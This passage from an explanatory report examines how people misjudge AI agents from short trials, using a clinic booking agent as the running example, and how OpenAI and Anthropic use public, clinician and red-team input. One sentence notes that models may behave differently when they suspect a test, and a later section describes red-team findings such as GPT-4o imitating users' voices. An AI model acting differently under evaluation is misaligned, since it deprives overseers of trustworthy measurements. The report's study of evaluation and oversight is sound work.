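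The bids also varied little. If the tool kept succeeding nine times out of ten, the chance to use it would be worth $0.45 on average, and at five out of ten it would be worth $0.25. People who had watched nine successes bid much less than $0.45. They had reason to be careful, because they now had to write the prompts themselves. Still, a good run in a trial does not always make people overconfident.

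### Stopping after one success

People who write instructions for a model face the same problem. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues watched ten people build a tutorial chatbot on GPT-3, including four professional programmers and three people with little or no programming experience. The tool they used, BotDesigner, let them test an instruction across different conversations, but they mostly worked by trial and error and tended to judge an instruction from a single success or failure. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) describes a similar tendency to decide that a model either can or cannot do something, with nothing in between.

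In an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Qian Yang, one of the researchers, called it very dangerous to believe that ChatGPT can give medical advice because it has given correct-sounding answers to three questions. Even a model that fails 63% of the time would get all three right about one time in 20. Someone without medical training also can't tell whether a correct-sounding answer is correct.

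The order people see successes and failures in matters too. Nourani, Roy and colleagues tested this in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (2021), using a tool that searched cooking videos for particular actions and objects. The tool, which predates today's language models, recognised carrots well and pineapples badly. The 110 students used it to check whether kitchen staff were following rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards.

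Everyone checked the same rules with the same tool, but about half began with the rules it handled well and the rest with those it handled badly. The first group made more mistakes than the second, apparently because they came to rely on the tool too much. The second group underestimated how well the tool recognised the things it was good at.

Some participants also saw explanations of the tool's answers, but these did not remove the effect of order. When students predicted what the tool would find in a new picture, they were right about 60% of the time with or without explanations, compared with 50% for guessing. Those who had seen explanations were more confident in their predictions.

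Even a careful impression from a trial may not carry over to everyday use, because models may behave differently when they suspect a test.

### Asking only for what the model suggests

The receptionist's request for parking directions may be an example of anchoring. In the classic experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65, although the number on the wheel was obviously irrelevant. *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020) reported that no earlier research had examined such biases in people's judgements of chatbots.

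A wheel only shifts a number, but examples can also shift what people think of making. David Jansson and Steven Smith named this effect design fixation in 1991. They gave designers problems such as a bicycle rack for a car or a measuring cup for blind people. According to *Exposure effects in design idea generation*, half of the participants saw a picture of an example design before they started, and the other half had only the written problem.

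The examples had deliberate flaws, some of which contradicted the instructions. The brief for a spill-proof coffee cup, reproduced in *Disposable Spill-Proof Coffee Cup*, ruled out straws and mouthpieces. According to *Studying design fixation with a computer based task*, people who had seen an example tended to repeat its main features, including its flaws, even when the researchers told them which features to avoid.

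Later researchers had mixed success replicating the result, which seems to depend partly on how familiar people already are with existing designs. A receptionist with eleven years at the front desk may be harder to influence about double slots than about what a confirmation message should contain, which she has probably never considered. The same effect appeared in earlier studies with AI, when dietitians asked for features that the answers already had and students' probes began to resemble the suggested ones.

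An idea that comes from an example can still be good. The harm is that the example can keep people from thinking of other ideas, such as the waiting list, and these missed ideas are hard to count. Researchers would need a second group of receptionists who never saw the agent, to find the good requests that only this group made.

Trying a single version can also make people too polite. In *Getting the Right Design and the Design Right*, Tohidi, Buxton and colleagues (2006) showed people paper prototypes of a control panel for home heating and cooling. People who saw only one design rated it higher and were more reluctant to criticise it than people who saw it alongside two alternatives. With nothing to compare it to, they may have felt that criticising the design meant criticising the person who made it.

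However, seeing three designs did not make people good at suggesting improvements, though Tohidi and colleagues had expected it to. They concluded that such tests can find problems but are a poor way to find solutions. The receptionist's objections may therefore deserve more weight than her proposals, and her general approval of the only agent she has tried deserves very little.

### Written requirements anchor people too

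A clinic that kept the receptionist away from the agent and relied on documents would still face these problems. In *Requirements Fixation*, Mohanani, Ralph and Shreeve (2014) asked 42 people to design something from the same list of wishes, which was randomly labelled either "requirements" or "ideas". The people given "requirements" produced significantly less original designs.

A designer who sticks closely to a real requirement is doing the job properly, since clinics don't always want originality. But calling a passing thought a "requirement" can give it the same authority. If the practice manager lists parking directions as a requirement, the developer may treat them as fixed and never ask what patients need to know before they arrive. Readers can also agree with a written statement as readily as with a prototype. The therapists and lawyers, for example, accepted every rule PolicyPad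 suggested.

Documents also leave people with wrong expectations of a model. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), participants wrote system prompts and predicted how strongly the model would show traits such as empathy. They overestimated the desirable traits and underestimated the undesirable ones. The researchers checked the predictions against measurements of activity inside the model, which may not match what a user would notice in its replies.

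*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) found that people predicted a chatbot's behaviour poorly from its system prompt, and that seeing typical outputs was not enough to give them an accurate picture either. On this evidence, the practice manager who has only read the instructions understands the agent no better than the receptionist who has only chatted with it.

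### What might help

Several remedies are cheap enough for a clinic to use, but few of them have good evidence from AI behind them:

| Remedy | Error it addresses | Tested with AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Write expectations before the trial | Both | Used in studies, but without a comparison group |
| Show several variants | Narrowing | Tested with paper designs and web adverts |
| Repeat the same input | Misjudging | Not as a way to correct people's expectations |
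| Bring unseen scenarios | Misjudging | Partly |
| Record wishes apart from capability notes | Both | No |
| Teach people known patterns of failure | Misjudging | Yes, with mixed results |
| Make the model seem less human | Misjudging | Yes, with a good result on mathematics problems |
| Display activity inside the model | Misjudging | Yes, with better predictions |

Before the session, the receptionist could write down ten patients she has in mind, what the agent should do for each, and how likely she thinks it is to succeed. Szymanski and colleagues had people write criteria before they saw any answers, and Anthis and colleagues paid participants $0.10 for each correct prediction of whether a diagram would succeed. Neither study had a group that skipped this step, so they can't show how much it helps. The list won't stop her from liking the line about parking, but it will show that she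 hadn't listed it beforehand. She may also become attached to the list, as moderators did when they said they were satisfied with rules they had never tested.

**Showing several variants.** Besides the work by Tohidi and colleagues, the main evidence comes from Dow, Glassco and colleagues (2010), in *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results*. Novice designers made web adverts. Some got feedback after each draft, while others made several drafts before getting any. The second group's adverts were more varied, attracted more clicks and got better ratings from experts. But the participants made the adverts themselves, so the result applies more directly to the clinic's developer than to its receptionist.

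A developer can make variants of a language model agent in minutes by changing its instructions. One agent could book immediately, another could ask two questions first, and a third could offer a choice of slots. The variants need to differ in ways that matter. The dietitians read answers from three companies' models and still asked for features they had just seen, perhaps because the answers were so similar.

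**Repeating the same input.** A language model can respond differently to the same message, and *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) notes that small changes in wording or formatting can turn a success into a failure. Suppose the agent now books the double slot for an interpreter 70% of the time. If the receptionist tries it once, she will probably see it work and cross it off her list. If she tries it five times, the chance that all five succeed is only 17%. She should restore the calendar between tries and reword the message in some of them. Even then, people who see four successes and one failure may not draw the right conclusion.

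The receptionist's test messages reflect what she thought of that morning. A colleague who hasn't watched the session can supply scenarios she hasn't tried, or the manager can take some from old messages. People found the provocative cases in *Botender* useful for revealing faults in a bot's instructions, but that doesn't show whether new scenarios also give people more accurate expectations.

The clinic could check this using the formula from Vafa and colleagues. The manager gives the receptionist 40 old requests that she hasn't tried and asks which ones she would leave to the agent. Say she picks 30, and the agent handles 27 of them correctly, or 90%. The manager then runs the other ten. If the agent gets nine of those right, its accuracy is also 90% on the requests she held back, so she gained no useful sense of where it fails from the session. If it gets only three right, she learned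 a good deal about where it fails.

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) found sizeable groups of questions on which a model was especially likely to fail. Teaching people about such patterns helped them anticipate errors, but it did not make people and the model more accurate as a team. Someone who knows that an answer is suspect still has to find the right one. The receptionist can do this more easily than most people because she can check the calendar. If she were warned that the agent makes mistakes when the patient's preferred day is full, she would know which bookings to look at.

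Following Dreyfuss and Raux, the clinic could change how the model appears to staff by calling it "the booking system" instead of giving it a first name. This costs nothing, but the evidence comes from mathematics problems and an old model. Showing people the activity inside the model also improved their predictions in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, and more so when the display covered the whole conversation instead of a single turn. A clinic that rents a commercial model usually can't access that activity.

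The receptionist could write what she wants on one sheet and what the agent did on another. A wish such as "a mother and her children should get neighbouring slots" then stays on the first sheet even if the agent failed at it. She should note whether each wish came from her work at the front desk, a mistake the agent made, or something the agent happened to mention. Given the result from Mohanani and colleagues, the manager might head the first sheet "wishes" until the clinic has decided which ones to require.

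The second sheet should record what she typed, how many tries succeeded, and which version of the model she used. For example, "Can't book families" becomes "failed twice in five tries, March version". When the developer changes the model, somebody has to rerun those tests, but the clinic can keep the list of wishes.

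## Do AI companies act on what stakeholders find?

The clinic can rewrite the instructions for its booking agent, but only the company that makes the underlying model can retrain it. OpenAI and Anthropic both consult people outside the company and have used some of their input in rules, training and safety tests. But in the companies' best-known public consultations, participants voted on principles or ranked answers that researchers had prepared, without trying a working model. The companies then decided which of the participants' wishes to adopt.

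### Public votes and surveys

Anthropic ran its main experiment with public input in 2023. According to *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 American adults voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own. The researchers turned the widely supported statements into a list of principles and trained a model on it. That model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and did about as well on language and mathematics. Anthropic later added a principle from this work, on respecting disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. Also in 2023, Meta held a forum in which more than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed principles for chatbots.

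OpenAI funded ten experiments in democratic input. It then announced a team to turn public opinion into changes to its models, Silicon Republic reported in January 2024. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree about the best answer. They ranked four prepared answers to each prompt, explained their ranking, and rated and wrote criteria for a good answer.

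Researchers can compare people in different countries when everyone judges the same prepared answers. But the participants, like the dietitians and teachers who also read such answers, couldn't ask the model anything themselves.

Researchers had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec, which the participants had not read. The participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. OpenAI warns that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

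To turn the disagreements into proposed rule changes, a researcher read people's responses and wrote proposals. Separately, a reasoning model wrote proposals and kept those that brought the Spec-based rankings closer to people's. The researcher noticed, and the automated method missed, that people wanted AI models to pick up indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a researcher could not read all the responses to a much larger survey. OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals. They did not take the final versions back to the participants, who therefore could not correct any misunderstandings.

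### What OpenAI changed and what it declined

OpenAI distinguished clarifications that fit its existing principles from changes to those principles. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. It declined a request for more political content tailored to particular people because of the risk of large-scale targeting, and it put off a request to allow erotica for consenting adults.

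The October version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) matches this account. The model may write a persuasive speech for an election candidate, but not a letter that plays on one neighbour's insecurities. That version still prohibited erotica in most contexts, although users and developers had been asking for a "grown-up mode" since the first version came out in May 2024. In another example, the model agrees to write a paragraph against conversion therapy, which fits the survey's finding about pseudoscience. But OpenAI does not credit the survey in these passages, so outsiders can't tell what it would have written without the survey.

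OpenAI had good reason to refuse political targeting, because thousands of campaigns could send targeted letters to millions of voters. Someone ranking four answers to one prompt may just see a useful letter, and has no reason to think about use on that scale. Nobody knows how many participants would have accepted OpenAI's reason.

In January 2026, OpenAI researchers published the criteria from the survey in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). They released about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, along with a shorter set of up to four popular and compatible criteria per prompt. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full set includes one criterion to leave out religious commentary and another to explain the Islamic context. The short set omits this disagreement.

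To check the criteria, 982 people ranked new answers to some of the prompts. When two answers scored differently on the criteria, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The full and short sets predicted preferences about equally well, which is convenient for developers. But this also means that a test of average preferences can't show when a minority's requirement has disappeared.

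The scoring used by Hitzig and colleagues put unusual requirements at a disadvantage, because nobody else rated the criteria that a participant added. When they scored answers on the full set of criteria, they multiplied each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who had rated it, so a criterion with 16 raters counted twice as much as an equally well-rated one with a single rater. The receptionist's interpreter rule would have had only one rater if she had added it to such a survey.

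### Clinicians change ChatGPT

AI companies regularly have outside experts test their models before release, but Feng and colleagues found little documentation of experts helping to write the rules. The most detailed account is OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Over several months, more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners wrote ideal answers to prompts about mental health, rated answers from several models, or gave general advice. OpenAI does not describe them exploring the model freely.

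OpenAI then revised the Model Spec to make some of its existing goals more explicit, for example that the model should respect users' real-world relationships and notice indirect signs of suicide risk. It retrained ChatGPT's default model. It also added two subjects to the standard safety tests for future releases: emotional reliance on AI, and mental health emergencies other than suicide. The company measured the results in three ways:

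| Subject | Drop in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | Answers that met OpenAI's standard in automated tests, before and after the update | Estimated drop in substandard answers in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% | 27% and 92% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% and 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 42% | 50% and 97% | About 80% |

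The clinicians compared the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o, an older model, so their ratings can't separate the effect of this update from the earlier move to GPT-5. The automated tests did compare the new version with the one it replaced, but they measured how well answers met OpenAI's own definitions of a good answer. In roughly a quarter of cases, clinicians also disagreed about whether an answer was undesirable. Since all three measures improved on all three subjects, the answers probably got better. How much of the improvement came from the clinicians is less clear, because OpenAI also used real conversations and user research.

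An hour of ordinary testing would probably not have revealed these failures. OpenAI estimates that one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania, so it selected difficult conversations for its tests. OpenAI also asked mental health professionals when ChatGPT should create safety summaries, which give it context from earlier messages, and how long it should keep using them.

Before ChatGPT for Clinicians was released, clinicians came closer to trying out a product. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional*, they tested 6,924 conversations about care, documentation and research, and physicians rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. If each conversation counted once, about 28 responses failed, and those failures are more useful for finding requirements than the percentage is.

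### Anthropic's invited advisers

Anthropic has more recently consulted invited advisers instead of a cross-section of the public. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) thank external reviewers in *Claude's Constitution*, the January 2026 version of the company's rules. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups.

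In one session, scholars of neuroscience and character formation discussed how a mentor can act as an outside conscience for someone under pressure. Anthropic's researchers then gave Claude a tool it could use mid-task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude often used the tool just before a consequential action, and misbehaved markedly less often in several internal tests. Anthropic gives no figures and has not worked out how much of the effect came from the reminder rather than the pause to use the tool.

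This idea came from thinking about how people behave, and nobody needed to try Claude to come up with it. So outsiders can influence a model without trying it, at least when researchers are willing to build what they suggest.

### From a tester's discovery to a product

Companies give working models mainly to specialists. Anthropic, for example, is giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains how OpenAI has used outside testers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. The paper does not give the number of people who have taken part.

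Some testers get an early model without safeguards, and others get a nearly finished version or the released product. Testing an early version can reveal what a model is capable of, but the findings may be out of date by release. Tests of the released product show what users will experience, but users already have it by then. Some testers explore freely, while others work through a set of topics and record each prompt, the answer, and how serious any problem is.

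Red teamers testing GPT-4o's speech found that the model sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice. Few people would have thought to forbid this in advance. After a red-teaming exercise, OpenAI's staff check whether an existing rule covers each finding. If none does, they decide whether to write a new rule or change the intended behaviour. In this case, they wanted the model to keep to its preset voices. The company then built safeguards, along with tests that detect when the voice departs from the preset one. Ahmad and colleagues do not report the results of later checks, but developers can rerun such tests on every new version.

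To test the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the ones red teamers had written. A classifier, also built on GPT-4, then checked whether the system refused or adequately rewrote prompts that broke the rules. This turns one person's discovery into many tests, but those tests will probably resemble the cases that person thought of.

At the clinic, the interpreter rule would go through similar steps, and people could lose it at any of them:

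| Step | What the clinic should do | How the finding could get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Record the case | Save the message, the calendar and the model version | The receptionist writes only "wrong length" |
| Write the rule | Give patients with an interpreter 20 minutes | The manager folds it into a vague rule about patients with extra needs |
| Make a test | Write ten messages that mention an interpreter in different ways, with the correct booking for each | Nobody records the correct booking |
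| Change the agent | Add the rule to the instructions | The developer leaves it for the next version |
| Recheck | Rerun the ten messages after every change to the model or the instructions | The supplier updates the model and nobody at the clinic notices |

A participant's wish can also fail to change a model's behaviour after the company has written it into its rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why the company's models do not fully follow the Spec. OpenAI usually writes the Spec for behaviour it expects within about three months, so training may lag behind. Training can accidentally teach something that conflicts with the Spec, and it can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answer in training for the wrong reason, then go wrong when the situation changes.

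In March 2026, OpenAI released a set of tests that covers as many of the Spec's rules as possible with a few examples each. The tests can help staff notice when a model doesn't follow a rule, but they won't reveal what stakeholders wanted if nobody made it a rule.

### Product teams try the model first

Most companies that build on a language model work with prompts and leave the main training to the model's developer. In *Content-Centric Prototyping of Generative AI Applications*, Subramonyam, Thakkar and colleagues (2024) watched 13 teams work with prompts in the summer of 2023. Each team had a designer, an engineer and a product manager, and spent a little over an hour designing a writing tool for a fictional marketing agency. All 39 participants could try the model in their own browser, though in some sessions one person took the lead and shared their screen throughout.

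The teams worked out many of the requirements while writing prompts. Most started with an existing advertisement and tried to write a prompt to produce something similar. They then varied the details, for example by replacing American football with tennis, to see whether the prompt still worked. Seeing the output led teams to set limits on length and discuss which tones to offer. One product manager tested whether a clothing advertisement might promote a negative body image.

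No marketer took part, so the teams guessed what marketers needed or asked Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. When one product manager asked Bard how clients approve advertisements, it described a much simpler process than any the manager had seen. Another assumed that Tesla advertisements should mainly target men of about 35. The study shows how readily a team uses a chatbot's answers in place of input from users. Because the researchers chose the participants, it doesn't measure how often real teams leave out the people who will use their product.

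Examples anchored these professionals too. In the first five sessions, the researchers gave teams a detailed example of a beauty product, and most teams designed a tool for that product. Later teams got examples from a beauty brand and a clothing brand and did better at designing a general tool. A developer who tests the clinic's agent on only one doctor's calendar could also design it too narrowly.

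Subramonyam and colleagues also point out that users can't see the assumptions in a prompt. If a team decides what "friendly" means and writes it into the instructions, a marketer may dislike the result without knowing that anyone made that decision. None of the study's participants had built a generative AI product before, so experienced teams may now handle this better.

### Is participation just for show?

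Sloane, Moss and colleagues, in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), point out that people often improve AI systems through unpaid work they never agreed to, such as labelling pictures to prove they are human. They also warn of "participation-washing", in which a company uses consultation to make a product look legitimate without giving people real influence. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, in *Power to the People?* (2022), similarly warn about organisations that co-opt participation for their own purposes.

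Companies can answer the complaint about pay fairly easily. Feng and colleagues report that OpenAI and its data partners paid the experts in its mental health workshops. Ahmad and colleagues recommend fair pay and psychological support for red teamers, who may have to read disturbing material. But OpenAI also revises the Model Spec in response to feedback forms and public criticism, and people presumably provide most of this feedback without pay.

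Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, and staff from across the company approve the final version. Outsiders can comment but have no vote, and OpenAI says public input is less likely to change its highest-level rules. The changes LLMBase reported fit the critics' account, since OpenAI adopted a clarification of its existing position and declined or delayed both requests that went against that position.

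OpenAI could reply that people already agreed with most of the Spec, so little needed to change. It could also say that a thousand people ranking answers one at a time are poorly placed to set policy on election manipulation. Both points are reasonable, but they would be more convincing if a consultation had clearly led the company to do something it did not already want to do.

Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* that consulting people about a general-purpose model is difficult even for well-meaning companies. The model has so many uses that people tend to discuss abstract principles rather than situations they know. The researchers suggest consulting people about a particular field, such as clinical care or journalism, and sharing the resulting rules among many products.

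OpenAI's work with clinicians supports that suggestion, because it dealt with one field and had the clearest effect on a product. But although OpenAI mentions user research, it does not describe asking people who write to ChatGPT in distress what they want from it.

For *Going Public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed staff at commercial AI labs about why public participation was rare. The staff thought participation was worthwhile but expensive, and teams did it separately. Staff also worried about exploiting people and found it hard to consult anyone about a system with no clear use. Companies had little incentive to publish what they did. The researchers concluded that participants had no decision-making power and little lasting effect on the labs.

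The conclusion about lasting effects now looks too strong, at least for expert participants. OpenAI still checks new models before release with tests developed with clinicians, long after the clinicians finished their work on them. It has also published its survey data and explained how it revises its rules. But there is little sign that participants have gained any power over decisions. OpenAI's staff still approve every change to the Model Spec, and Anthropic decides which of its advisers' ideas to test.
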